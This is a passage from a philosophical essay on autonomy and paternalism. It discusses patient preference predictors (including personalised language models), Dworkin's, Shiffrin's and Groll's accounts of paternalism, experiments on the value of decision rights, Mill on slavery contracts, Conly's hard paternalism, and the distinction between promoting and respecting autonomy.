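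Georg Starke and colleagues later used machine learning to train a predictor on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. According to *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), it was up to 70.6% accurate at predicting whether people would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped, and it was more accurate than their partners. This is just above the 0.7 at which Tom should take over from Ruth, but that is a coincidence and doesn't justify relying on the predictor. Tom's judgment was compared with Ruth's own, whereas S can't offer a judgment, so the predictor has to be compared with her relatives.

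The more ambitious proposal is a personalised patient preference predictor (P4), a language model trained further on one person's emails, medical records and other material so that it can answer as that person would. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, expect it to be more accurate than predictors based on demographic data, but they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people train an AI agent to act as their proxy in planning future care, and report 86.7% agreement with it. That is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and the participants were competent people who had just told the agent what they cared about.

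Nobody can check the prediction for a patient like S. Earp and colleagues point out that even if she recovered and said what she wanted, her illness might have changed her answer. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that the personalised version adds much. If S's emails reveal what she wanted, her family can read them. If they don't, the model will produce a plausible answer that at best reflects what people in general prefer.

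Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that even if these problems disappeared and the machine were always right, using it wouldn't respect the patient's autonomy, because respecting autonomy is more than delivering the "right" treatment. If matching someone's values were enough, he argues, it should also be enough for patients who *can* decide. A doctor could then secretly give a competent patient a placebo if the patient would probably have approved. Annoni thinks the better reasons for building predictors are to honour the patient's individual identity and to ease her family's burden.

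Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that their view doesn't justify the placebo. Deceiving a competent patient undermines a decision she can make herself, whereas S can no longer make one, so the closest anyone can come to respecting her autonomy is to act on the values she held when she could. They also object that Annoni's demand for explicit, specific consent at the time would rule out much accepted practice, including prescription renewals and the emergency treatment of unconscious people. But they agree with him that respect for autonomy is more than preference satisfaction, and they know of nobody who seriously argues otherwise.

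This reply seems right about S, for whom using a good prediction is better than ignoring what she cared about. But the prediction still isn't equivalent to a choice. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, explain the difference using Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's earlier work on advance directives, which record people's wishes in case they lose capacity. A directive is evidence of what someone wants, but it is also "performative" because by writing it she exercises her authority over what will happen. Correctly predicting her wishes doesn't exercise that authority, just as correctly predicting every vote isn't the same as holding an election.

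Funer and Hempeler therefore want at least as much effort to go into helping people write directives. The predictive software might also help with this. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion from Ballantyne and Style that the model draft a directive while the person is still well, so that she can correct and approve it. The final directive might match the model's prediction exactly, but she would have made the decision.

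### The diabetic who refuses insulin

In *Respect for autonomy*, Kious (2016) considers a diabetic who autonomously decides not to take insulin. Most people think that doctors shouldn't force it on her. One explanation, which Kious calls the agent-constitution of the good, is that an autonomous person's desires and goals determine what is best for her. On this view, taking insulin isn't in her interest once she has refused it, so helpers who accept the view never have to choose between a competent person's decision and her good.

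Kious argues that agent-constitution is appealing but false, and that autonomous people can be mistaken about their own good even when it seems to depend only on their aims. He thinks the view looks true because people tend to overlook what constrains someone's good in private decisions that affect only that person.

The patient's reasons affect how far the two aims diverge. If she refuses insulin because she wrongly believes it will make her blind, both her informed preferences and her autonomy give a doctor reason to correct her. Suppose instead that she hates injections so much that she would accept a shorter life to avoid them, and her other preferences agree with that judgment. Then satisfying her preferences and respecting her decision both mean leaving her alone. Only a helper with some other theory of welfare would see a conflict.

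A third possibility is that she wants above all to see her grandchildren grow up. She knows that insulin gives her the best chance of doing so, but she has persuaded herself that she will be one of the lucky few who manage without it. Her own aims give her reason to accept the treatment she is refusing. Insulin doesn't work when added to food, but suppose it did and a helper could secretly give it to her that way. He might satisfy her most important preferences better than she would, but he would also take the decision away from her.

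One could avoid the conflict by denying that her refusal is autonomous. That is plausible if she is panicking or would disown the refusal on reflection. But competent people often misjudge their chances, and if every bad judgment counted as non-autonomous, people would be left only the decisions they got right. If Kious is correct, it is better to admit that letting her decide may be worse for her, even by her own standards. The usual objections to interfering with her would then have to hold even if she ends up worse off.

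### Haworth's argument

Haworth thought that utilitarians had a reason of their own to care about autonomy, whether or not people wanted it. He argued for this in an article of 1984 called "Autonomy and Utility". As Sprigge (1989), in *Utilitarianism and Respect for Human Life*, reports it, the argument rests on the claim that only autonomous pleasures belong to a person's real good. For a utilitarian who counts preferences instead of pleasures, the argument can be reconstructed like this:

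1. Satisfying people's preferences matters because it is good for the people who have them.
2. Satisfying a preference is good for someone only if the preference is really her own.
3. A preference is really her own only if it is autonomous.
4. A preference utilitarian should therefore count only the satisfaction of autonomous preferences.
5. People can have autonomous preferences only if they are themselves autonomous to some degree.
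6. A preference utilitarian must therefore give autonomy a special place, as a condition of everything else that counts.

If this works, Clara's indifference to autonomy doesn't settle her case, because we can still ask whether her contentment is her own. In a book published two years later, Haworth went further and argued that liberty and happiness are worth little or nothing without autonomy.

Sprigge found the argument unconvincing. He granted that a pleasure forced on someone from outside may not satisfy her deeply. But he thought that if it does, any utilitarian should count it as good, however it became a pleasure. He added that education ought to give people the capacity for new pleasures, as well as those they would have had anyway. For instance, a child whose parents make her practise the violin may come to love it, and it would be odd to discount her enjoyment because she didn't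 choose to acquire the taste.

Sprigge's objection applies to the second premise, and a preference utilitarian can make the same point about preferences. Haworth could answer that the young violinist later makes the music her own, but he would then need a way to tell education from indoctrination, as defenders of historical accounts do.

The fourth step also has an unpleasant consequence. If only autonomous preferences count, few of a thoroughly indoctrinated person's preferences count, and her wish to visit her sister might not be one of them. Haworth could say instead that non-autonomous preferences count for less, but then autonomy would no longer be a condition of everything else that counts.

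Even if every step is sound, the argument establishes only that people should form their preferences autonomously, not that they should make their own decisions. Suppose Clara had grown up free and thought carefully about her values before entering the household. Her master could satisfy all her autonomous preferences while making every decision for her.

### Respecting only autonomous preferences

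Valdman (2007), in *Respecting Persons, Respecting Preferences*, also gives autonomous preferences a special status, because he thinks part of respecting someone as a person is helping her satisfy them. In his view, the state has a prima facie obligation, which other considerations can outweigh, to do this for its citizens. The obligation doesn't depend on whether satisfying these preferences makes people better off, so Sprigge's point about deeply satisfying pleasures is no objection to it.

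Valdman explains the special status by comparing preferences with property. People can acquire an object by accident, as when an unknown relative leaves them money, but they can own a preference only by making it their own. He argues that the same features make a preference autonomous and worthy of respect. He contrasts Mary, who wants to be a painter for good reasons and in keeping with her character, with Jim, whose taste for detective fiction has the wrong kind of history and no connection to the rest of his values. On Valdman's view, the state has a reason to help Mary that it doesn't have to help Jim.

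Valdman also rejects Ronald Dworkin's view that the state should consider only people's preferences about what they themselves will enjoy, not those about what others get. On Valdman's account, Ruth's preference that her brother have his operation can deserve as much respect as her preference for Lisbon.

Valdman's theory can tell a helper which preferences to satisfy without requiring him to make the recipient more autonomous. Valdman notes that a prisoner chained to a dungeon wall is not an autonomous person, even though his preferences may pass all the usual tests for autonomy. A guard who brought the prisoner exactly the books he wanted would satisfy an autonomous preference while leaving him in chains. The theory is perhaps closer to promoting autonomy when the recipient wants to *do* something. If Mary wants to paint, the state can help by giving her a studio, but painting the pictures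 for her wouldn't satisfy her wish.

### Autonomy as one more preference

A defender of preference satisfaction can say that autonomy matters only because people want it. Most adults want to choose their own work, friends and medical treatment. On this view, a helper who ignores those wishes has an incomplete account of people's utility functions and should add the wishes to it.

In Ruth's case, let v be the value she places on choosing the course herself. Her own choice is then worth 7.6 + v, and Tom should decide for her only if p is above 0.7 + v/8. If v is 1, he has to be right more than 82.5% of the time. If v is more than 2.4, he should leave the choice to her even if he is certain to be right. Scanlon's anniversary present fits the same pattern, because the husband prefers a present that *he* has chosen.

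v can differ from one decision to another, which explains why people insist on making some decisions themselves and gladly leave others to an accountant. It can also differ from person to person. A review, *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, pooled four studies and estimated that 54% of patients preferred to have surrogates decide for them. The estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 17% to 90%. The figure was 2% in one study and above 57% in the other three. But evidently many patients would rather not decide, and it would be hard to defend a helper who insisted that they do so for the sake of their autonomy.

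The helper may find v hard to measure. When Ruth compares the courses, she thinks about teachers and rents, not about how much she values making the comparison. If Tom studied her preferences before booking, he might find no sign that she cared who chose, and she might not discover that she cared until she received his confirmation email.

A more serious difficulty arises when Ruth has told Tom that she will choose for herself. Suppose v is 1, and Tom knows which course is right but Ruth won't take his word for it. His booking it is worth 10 to her and choosing for herself is worth 8.6, so he books it. When she protests, he can truthfully reply that he considered her wish to decide and that it was outweighed. This is unlikely to satisfy Ruth, because she was telling him what she had decided to do, not offering him a consideration to weigh.

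The preference theorist could make v larger whenever someone insists on deciding. But if v must outweigh everything else each time a competent person insists, even when the diabetic refuses the treatment that her own aims favour, then it no longer measures how much anyone wants to choose and is just another way of writing the rule that the decision is hers. The reply is more convincing about Clara, who has never asked to decide anything. To answer it in her case, a defender of autonomy has to explain how she can be missing something important that she neither wants nor would enjoy.

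## Paternalism

When Tom booked the course that Ruth had said she would choose herself, he was right about her preferences, and he had even counted her wish to decide. Most people would still call the booking paternalistic. Gerald Dworkin, who also developed one of the hierarchical accounts of autonomy, defines the word in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. On his analysis, a helper acts paternalistically towards a recipient if three conditions hold:

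1. The act or omission interferes with the recipient's liberty or autonomy.
2. The recipient hasn't consented to it.
3. The helper's only reason is the belief that it will make the recipient better off, or otherwise serve her interests, values or good.

The second condition doesn't require a refusal. A patient who takes a placebo without knowing it hasn't refused anything, but she hasn't consented either.

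Interference is harder to define. Dworkin imagines a father who doubts that his daughter can handle money, so he leaves her share to another child with instructions to spend it in the daughter's interests. She had no claim to the money, so it's hard to say what he has interfered with, though she may well feel that he has treated her as a child. The word "only" in the third condition is also a problem, because few laws have a single purpose. In his 1971 article *Paternalism*, which has the same title as his encyclopedia entry, Dworkin mentions a Rhode Island court that upheld a motorcycle helmet law partly because injured riders might end up living at public expense.

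Philosophers distinguish soft paternalists from hard ones by what they are willing to override. In Mill's example, someone is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him (in Dworkin's version, because he speaks only Japanese). A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes permissible to stop him even then.

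Dworkin also distinguishes weak from strong paternalism, which is easy to confuse with the distinction between soft and hard. A weak paternalist interferes only with people's means, when those means are likely to defeat their own ends. She would force a seat belt on a driver who cares more about safety than convenience. A strong paternalist would also force a helmet on a rider who prefers the wind in his hair, because she thinks he has the wrong ends. Paternalism can be both weak and hard. Forcing insulin on the competent diabetic who wants to see her grandchildren grow up would be weak because it would serve her own end, and hard because it would override her voluntary decision.

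### Three reasons for burning a letter

Suppose a university in Lisbon offers Ruth a place and, after a month's thought, she decides to turn it down and work for her father. She writes to the university and asks Tom to post the letter. He burns it and sends an acceptance in her name.

Tom might have done this for her welfare, because he believes that living abroad enriches any life. He might have done it for her preferences, because he correctly predicted that by her own standards she would regret staying and be glad she went. Or he might have done it for her future autonomy. If she works for her father, she will depend on him alone for her job, home and income, whereas a year in Lisbon would leave her able to support herself in several ways.

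All three versions of Tom interfere without consent. They also meet the third condition, because it covers Ruth's interests and values as well as her welfare. The Tom who cares about autonomy could avoid meeting it only by claiming that he didn't act for Ruth's sake, and that she was just a convenient means of increasing the amount of autonomy in the world. He would then not be acting paternalistically, but treating Ruth that way would be worse than paternalism.

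Ruth's complaints don't apply equally to all three versions of Tom. If she says that Tom forced his values on her, the welfare-minded Tom has no good answer, while the Tom who followed her preferences can reply that the values were hers. The Tom who cares about autonomy is in between, because he has also imposed a value on her if she cares more about being close to her family than about independence. But he has the best answer if she complains that he has left her less able to run her own life. The Tom who followed her preferences would have burned an acceptance just as readily if he had predicted that she would be happier working for her father. None of the three has an answer to Ruth's complaint that the decision was hers to make.

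Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, thinks it matters a great deal whose standard the paternalist uses. His main example is Mr. R., a 42-year-old man who was paralysed from the neck down in a riding accident and will need a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days after the accident, with his mental capacities intact, he asks the doctors to disconnect it. But two years earlier, imagining such an accident, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern wants to refuse his request because the trauma has cut him off from the values he has long lived by.

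Ben-Moshe calls this internal paternalism, because the intern appeals to what Mr. R. himself really values. A doctor is an external paternalist if they give blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks the patient's religion is mistaken. Ben-Moshe thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify, since it protects people's own values instead of replacing them.

However, the evidence for those values can be weak. When Mr. R. spoke to his wife, he was healthy and did not know what living on a ventilator was like, so his present request may be better informed than what he told her then.

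Ben-Moshe also asks whether the person could come to accept the paternalist's standard through her own deliberation. This makes Tom's action harder to justify. If Ruth could have recognised on reflection that she really wanted to go, Tom could have shown her his reasons and then posted whatever letter she wrote. If no amount of thought would have convinced her, it is less clear that he was serving her own preference. Because death is irreversible, the intern has a better excuse for acting before Mr. R. agrees.

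### Who knows best

Mill held that society may never compel an adult merely for his own good. Much of his argument is that even the most ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and care more about how their lives go than anyone else does. When the public interferes in purely personal matters, he wrote, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly and in the wrong place".

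The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen replied that nobody had proved that most adults know their interests so well, or pursue them so steadily, that compulsion could never help them. Mill himself admitted large exceptions to the claim when he discussed government in general. Dworkin concludes that the argument can support only a fairly weak presumption against paternalism, whereas Mill had announced an absolute ban.

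Even the presumption disappears if the helper predicts perfectly, because he is past the threshold at which prediction beats choice. Mill's defender could say that respect for Ruth's decisions is part of her good, so Tom can't improve her life by overriding them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the belief that nobody can make a person better off by putting her in an experience machine. But Tom can include the value of that respect in his prediction, so this defence works only if the respect is always worth more than whatever he could gain for her.

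Dworkin finds another argument in Mill besides the one about knowledge. Mill wrote that a man's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", and not because it is best in itself. On this view, choosing is valuable even when the choice is unwise, so better prediction can't undermine the argument. But the argument doesn't yet explain why it is wrong to override the choice.

### Insult and subordination

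In a 2000 article on paternalism in contract law, Seana Shiffrin argued that paternalism is wrong because of the paternalist's attitude. In her view, a paternalist substitutes his own judgment or agency for another person's on a matter properly under her control, because he considers his own superior. This insults her as someone capable of running her own life. Shiffrin doesn't require the paternalist to aim at the other person's good, so Tom could be acting paternalistically even if he burned Ruth's letter for the sake of her worried mother, provided he thought himself the better judge of how Ruth should treat her mother.

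Jonathan Quong's account in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) is similar, though he does require the paternalist to aim at the other person's good. The paternalist must also act on a negative judgment of that person's ability to secure it, even with the relevant information. Quong thinks this wrongs the person by treating them as less than a free and equal citizen. His account doesn't require interference with anyone's liberty, so it covers the father in Dworkin's example, who took nothing from his daughter but judged her unfit to manage money.

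If Tom's low opinion of Ruth's judgment is correct, he might argue that its truth excuses it, as truth is a defence to libel. He might add that the prediction method is more accurate than everybody, himself included, so he isn't looking down on Ruth in particular.

Suppose Ruth is playing chess in the park and a grandmaster reaches over and moves her bishop. He is certainly the better player, and it is probably the right move. She can admit both and still be annoyed, because it wasn't his game. She is offended that he treated his superior skill as authority over the board. A perfect predictor could likewise have no false beliefs about Ruth and still put itself above her. Its accuracy may even make the subordination worse, since she could never appeal its decisions by pointing to a mistake.

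This reply saves the argument, but the argument now depends on the claim that the decision belongs to Ruth, just as the grandmaster's offence depends on the game being hers.

### Whose decision it is

Daniel Groll tried to explain that claim in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012). He distinguishes two ways in which a person's will can be decisive. It is *substantively* decisive if the helper weighs it with everything else that bears on the person's good and it outweighs the rest. It is *structurally* decisive if it removes those other considerations from the helper's deliberation. A competent adult's decisions about her own affairs are supposed to have the structural kind of authority.

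This explains why Ruth wasn't satisfied to hear that Tom had weighed her wish to choose. On Groll's view, Tom is free to think she is wrong and to argue with her at length, but he must not treat her own good as a reason to overrule her.

This argument doesn't depend on who is likelier to be right, so it would hold even if predictions were perfect. But it is difficult to say when a will has this authority. The wills of small children and delirious patients don't, so the theory needs a standard of competence. Seat belt laws are a problem for the theory even when the driver is a competent adult. Fastening a seat belt takes a few seconds and greatly reduces the risk of serious injury, but if the driver's will settles the matter, a law that compels him for his own good wrongs him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kantian views that are often absolute in this way.

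Anyone who finds that too strict could borrow a distinction from Dworkin. A seat-belt law leaves people free to drive wherever they like, but a ban on mountaineering could take away an activity central to someone's life. Perhaps only decisions this central to the person's life have structural authority. But someone then has to judge how much each kind of decision matters, which brings back some of the weighing that Groll's distinction was meant to exclude.

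### What people give up to keep a decision

The arguments about insult and authority assume that people care about deciding for themselves even when it doesn't get them a better result. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured this in an experiment. One participant, the principal, began with the right to choose between two versions of a project and to decide how much effort to put into it. An effort of 40 gave a 40% chance of success. Whoever held the right paid for the effort. The principal could offer the right to another participant, the agent, by setting a minimum effort. The agent received the right only if the effort he had chosen was at least that high.

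In one of the ten games, success paid the principal 180 points with her favourite version and 140 with the agent's, and failure paid 100 either way. An effort of 40 cost 16 points. If she kept the right and chose 40, she would earn 164 points with a probability of 0.4 and 84 with a probability of 0.6, which averages 116. If she handed it over and the agent put an effort of 40 into his favourite version, she would earn 140 or 100 with the same probabilities and pay nothing for the effort, which also averages 116. So a principal who cared only about her average earnings should set the minimum at 40. If she set it at 60, she would hand over the right only if doing so earned her an average of at least 124, so she would require 8 extra points to give up the decision.

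A high minimum could also reflect a dislike of risk or concern about what the agent earns. The experimenters therefore turned each principal's choices into two lotteries, one with the payoffs from keeping the decision right and the other with those from handing it over at her minimum. With no decision right involved, the principals stated the smallest certain sum they would accept instead of playing each lottery. If they had cared only about payoffs, the two sums should have matched. On average, the sum for the handing-over lottery was higher, so they had been sacrificing payoffs to stay in charge.

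Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) repeated the experiment in a study with 210 participants, reported in the working paper *The intrinsic value of decision rights*. They confirmed the result for individuals, finding no significant difference between their individual principals and the original ones. They also had pairs of people act jointly as principal. Pairs who agreed easily put a low value on the decision right, often indistinguishable from zero, while pairs who quarrelled valued it about twice as highly as individuals did. This difference between pairs came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

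*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) describes experiments in France and Japan that also found that people put a positive value on control. The experiments tested three possible motives: independence from others, power, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance made a significant difference, which is a little surprising if people value making decisions mainly because they hate having someone else in charge.

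However, none of the participants had a decision taken away after making it. The principals could keep the right to decide, and the experiments measured the price at which they would give it up. A helper could use such a price to estimate how much Ruth values choosing for herself, and the prices are useful evidence that this value is not usually zero. But he can't determine from the price whether he may take the decision from her once the gain exceeds it. Homeowners also have prices at which they would sell, and a buyer may not force a sale just by offering more.

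### Selling oneself into slavery

A helper who cares about autonomy may think he can justify more interference than other paternalists can, because he restricts people's choices only to give them more choice later. The classic case, from the last chapter of Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), is a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. Mill thought the law was right not to enforce it. He argued that we leave people alone in their own affairs out of regard for their liberty, and that a man who sells himself defeats this purpose by giving up all future use of his liberty. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that he be "free not to be free".

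For someone who wants as much autonomy as possible over a whole life, the calculation is easy, because the man loses one choice now and keeps thousands later. But the same calculation also counts against other commitments. A soldier who enlists for six years gives up a great many choices, and the lawyer who joined a strict convent gave up even more. Mill saw that his reasons applied more widely. He answered that life continually requires people to accept particular limits on their freedom, but not to give it up altogether. That answer allows enlistment, but it is less clear whether it allows the nun's lifelong vow of obedience.

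The nun remains free, legally at least, because she can walk out. Mill's proposal would give the slave the same freedom. It asks the courts only to refuse to enforce the contract, so he could still obey his master every day for the rest of his life if he wanted to. Shiffrin argued that a court can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract without being paternalistic, because it doesn't want to help with exploitation. That reason seems to apply more strongly to slavery. So the slavery case supports a helper who burns letters less than it first appears to.

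Later writers have defended more active interference. Donald Regan argued in 1974 that paternalism can be justified when it leaves the person with more freedom overall. Dworkin asks what fully rational people would agree to in advance, and thinks they would accept some paternalism as a kind of insurance against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. They would be most likely to accept paternalism that protects their ability to consider and carry out their own decisions, so preventing someone from taking a drug that would destroy her mind is easier to justify than most interference. For suicide he suggests a waiting period, perhaps with a board consisting of a psychologist and a member chosen by the applicant. The board would have to talk with the applicant, who wouldn't need its approval.

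Joel Feinberg reached a similar conclusion about slavery without giving up soft paternalism. Hardly anyone would sell himself into slavery voluntarily, testing whether he had would be expensive and unreliable, and a mistake would be catastrophic. A state could therefore reasonably treat every such contract as involuntary. This argument avoids trading present autonomy against future autonomy, but it does not address the rare person whose choice really is voluntary.

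For that person, the reply to Mill is that the helper still takes the decision away. Robert Nozick accepted that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. Feinberg compared a person's authority over her own life to the sovereignty of a state. A country that merges with its neighbour exercises its sovereignty for the last time, but foreign powers that stopped the merger to preserve that sovereignty would hardly be respecting it. Dworkin himself wrote elsewhere that nothing in the idea of autonomy prevents someone from wholeheartedly defining himself as a slave.

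Even if this reply is too strict about slavery, it seems right about Ruth's letter. Tom's best argument was that some decisions destroy the ability to make any others, but Ruth's doesn't, because she can leave her father's firm next year. He has overridden her actual decision in order to protect later decisions that she may or may not make, and she never agreed to that.

Prior agreement would change the case. When Ulysses tells his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders, Dworkin thinks they can in good conscience refuse to untie him. Ruth could likewise ask Tom to hold any letter of refusal for a week in case she panicked. That request would permit him to delay her letter, but not to write an acceptance.

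### Forcing people towards their own ends

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly rejects the idea that decisions deserve this much protection. She relies on psychological research showing that people make predictable mistakes in pursuing their own goals. They discount the future, ignore risks they know about, and underestimate their own chances of bad luck. If people are bad at choosing means to their own ends, she argues, the state should sometimes choose for them and enforce that choice. For example, she would ban cigarettes and require people to save for retirement.

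Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein had drawn a milder conclusion from similar research. They proposed "nudges", which make a better choice more likely without removing any options. One example is enrolling employees in a pension automatically and letting them opt out. Conly thinks nudges are often too weak and also manipulative, whereas a ban at least restricts people openly. She sets four conditions for a ban: the behaviour must really conflict with people's long-term ends, the ban must work, its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, and it must be at least as efficient as any other measure.

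Conly's paternalism is weak in Dworkin's sense, because it is meant to serve people's own ends, but it is also hard. She denies that it is insulting. In her view, respect means treating people according to their actual abilities, and admitting weaknesses that everyone shares is not an insult.

The main objection to Conly is that legislators are unlikely to know people's ends or to be free of the biases they want to correct. Dworkin noticed part of this problem in discussing smokers who want to stop but lack the willpower. A ban would help them achieve their own goal, but it would also apply to smokers who don't want to be stopped, including some who have considered the risks and would rather smoke. Conly can reply that every law generalises, and that a rule may be worth having if it helps far more people than it frustrates, but this reply depends on legislators having correctly estimated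 how many people are in each group.

This answer wouldn't work against a government that knew everyone's ends perfectly, so a critic would have to argue instead that the decision wasn't the government's to make. But Conly is defending laws for actual societies, so it matters how people in them behave when they can restrict others for their own good.

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, tested this with 303 participants in Cologne, called Choice Architects. Each decided which of three payment plans would be available to a later participant, the Chooser. In one menu, the plans were nothing today and €15 in six months, €3 today and €10 in six months, and €5 today and €1 in six months. The Architects gained nothing by removing a plan. They could also send the Chooser a message or mark any plan as inadvisable, so nobody had to remove a plan merely to warn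 against it. The Chooser ranked all three plans without knowing which were available, so removing one couldn't spare the Chooser the effort of resisting temptation.

Ambuehl and colleagues found that in the main rounds, the Architects removed the least patient plan 32.7% of the time, the middle plan 11.6% and the most patient plan 5.1%. About 38% of them never removed anything. Those who did usually meant well, and one explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself." When they removed a plan, they said 65% of the time that the smaller menu was better for the Chooser, and about a quarter of the time that it was worse.

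The experimenters then checked what the Architects were trying to protect people from. Economists often defend this sort of restriction as a cure for present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. If present bias had been the Architects' concern, they should have interfered less when every payment was at least a week away. They interfered at least as much, so they seem to have disapproved of impatience itself.

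Architects who were more patient about money when choosing for themselves required more patience from others, and believed more strongly that this would help. If Architects had been trying to spare others their own mistakes, the impatient ones should have been stricter. Architects also overestimated how similar other people's choices would be to their own, so patient and impatient Architects expected their restrictions to affect Choosers about equally often, even though the patient ones imposed tighter limits.

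The Architects partly took Choosers' wishes into account. They restricted a Chooser who described himself as impatient and unhappy about it more than one who was impatient and content. This gives Conly's position some support, and she could add that a public health agency would have better evidence than a laboratory participant with a few euros at stake. But the pattern also appeared when the same participants gave their opinions on real policies. People who drank little were more strongly in favour of higher alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country, where they would never have to pay them.

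## Whether autonomy is to be promoted or respected

Suppose two fathers in Ruth's town each plan to burn a letter written by a grown-up daughter, and Tom knows that a scandal would stop them. If he burned Ruth's letter and let everyone find out, both fathers would be shamed into posting their daughters' letters instead. This would override Ruth's decision but protect the decisions of the two daughters. A helper who wants as much autonomy as possible overall therefore has a reason to burn Ruth's letter that has nothing to do with her own good.

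The example adapts one from Darwall's *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (2006). In Darwall's version, seeing you interfere with A would shock B into giving up a plan to interfere with C in exactly the same way, so one interference happens whatever you do. If only the amount of interference mattered, you would have no reason on balance to leave A alone, but Darwall thinks that A's claim to autonomy gives you one.

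### Two pacifists and a mob

Promoting a value means acting so that there is as much of it as possible, across all agents and times. Respecting it means not violating it in one's own dealings, even where a violation would bring about more of it. The philosopher Philip Pettit used to call respecting a value "honouring" it. His *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000) illustrates the difference with two pacifists who care only about non-violence. One refuses to fight whatever happens, while the other would fight a war to end all wars because that would reduce violence overall. The two kinds of pacifist often agree in practice. The Quakers and Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War, but they disagreed about the Second.

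The pacifists agree about what is valuable, so persuading a helper to value autonomy instead of utility doesn't settle how he should act on that value. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that promotes the good. Cummiskey (2020), in *Consequentialism*, reports a common objection that such a theory rules out no action on principle alone. The objection still applies when the good is autonomy instead of happiness.

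Robert Nozick made the same point about rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He used the term "utilitarianism of rights" for a theory on which everyone should minimise the total number of rights violations. Such a theory might require an official to punish an innocent man if that would calm a mob about to kill several people. Nozick thought that rights are instead "side constraints" on what each person may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that, on his view, A may not kill B even to prevent W from killing X, Y and Z. If A refrains, only W violates the constraint.

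Nozick defended side constraints by appealing to the separateness of persons. Someone may sensibly accept a painful operation to avoid worse pain later, because the same person benefits. But when one person suffers for another, no "social entity" gains, and the person who suffers has no other life in which to be compensated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a utilitarian needn't believe in a social entity, and can hold that it is rational to reduce net harm, whoever suffers it. It adds that even if nobody has reason to accept harm for a stranger's sake, it takes a further argument to show that imposing the harm on someone *wrongs* him.

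Nozick noticed that an argument against sacrificing one person for another doesn't rule out paternalism. When Tom burns Ruth's letter for her own good, he isn't sacrificing her for anyone else. A constraint that rules this out has to protect her choices, including those that make her worse off.

### Chappell and the footbridge

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that valuing autonomy is by itself no reason to reject consequentialism. He uses the well-known footbridge case. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people on a track. You are on a bridge above it, beside a man large enough to stop the trolley if you pushed him off, though the fall would kill him. Many people would say that respect for the man's autonomy forbids pushing him. Chappell's argument that it doesn't can be set out like this:

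1. To value autonomy is to want people to live the lives they choose, treating each person as the final authority on what would be good within their own life.
2. Death prevents people from living the lives they choose, whether someone kills them or lets them die.
3. Everyone's autonomy matters equally, so it is better that five people have it than that one does.
4. Pushing the man therefore does more for autonomy than leaving him alone.
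5. Anyone who thinks that pushing is wrong must rely on a further principle, such as that doing harm is worse than allowing it.
6. Nothing in the idea of autonomy supplies that principle.

Chappell finds it odd that people say autonomy requires us to defer to the man about what happens to his body, but seldom notice that it also requires us to defer to the five about what we *let* happen to theirs.

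He thinks there is a strong practical case for rights not to be killed or used without permission, since those rights are fairly easy to satisfy, so he isn't recommending that people push strangers off bridges. A right to have everyone else ensure that things go as one wishes would be much harder to satisfy. Most consequentialists also deny that agents should calculate before every act. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) recommends that people decide on some other basis if that best promotes the good. He cites the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who remarked that no sound utilitarian ever expected a lover to kiss his mistress with an eye to the common good. A consequentialist Tom might therefore make it a firm rule never to burn letters. But he would keep the rule because of what it achieves for people overall, whereas Ruth might think he owed it to her.

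Raz's example of the man in the pit supports the second premise. If a pit can take away a person's autonomy even though nobody pushed him in, a trolley can too.

### Authority over one's own life

Kantians can reject the first premise, that valuing autonomy means wanting people to get the lives they choose. On their view, autonomy is a person's authority over her own affairs. The man on the bridge has authority over his body, and the five have authority only over theirs. The five would no doubt like someone to push him, but deferring to them about their own lives doesn't mean using him to save them.

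A runaway trolley can kill people but can't override anyone's decision, because only agents can do that. Leaving the man alone lets five people die but violates nobody's authority, while pushing him violates his. So even a helper who only wanted to minimize violations would have no reason to push.

But suppose a murderer set the trolley going. A helper who minimised violations would then push, since one violation would prevent five, just as he would punish the innocent man to calm Nozick's mob. Redefining autonomy as authority deals with the original footbridge case, but it doesn't show that we should respect authority rather than promote it.

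The reply also has to explain why a person's authority includes a claim not to be pushed but no claim to be saved by any means necessary. Chappell suspects that Kantians have simply assumed this. They require consent before anyone causes harm, but not before anyone allows it. One answer is that everyone must be able to have authority over their own body at the same time. If the five could demand whatever they needed to stay alive, the man's body would be at their disposal, and he wouldn't have authority over it. That seems a good reason to limit claims to rescue, though it doesn't show that there are none. If you could stop the trolley by pulling a brake, the five could surely demand that you pull it.

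Another problem with treating autonomy as only authority is that Raz's man in the pit would not have lost any autonomy. A helper would have plenty of reasons to get him out, but concern for his autonomy wouldn't be one of them.

### Demands and care

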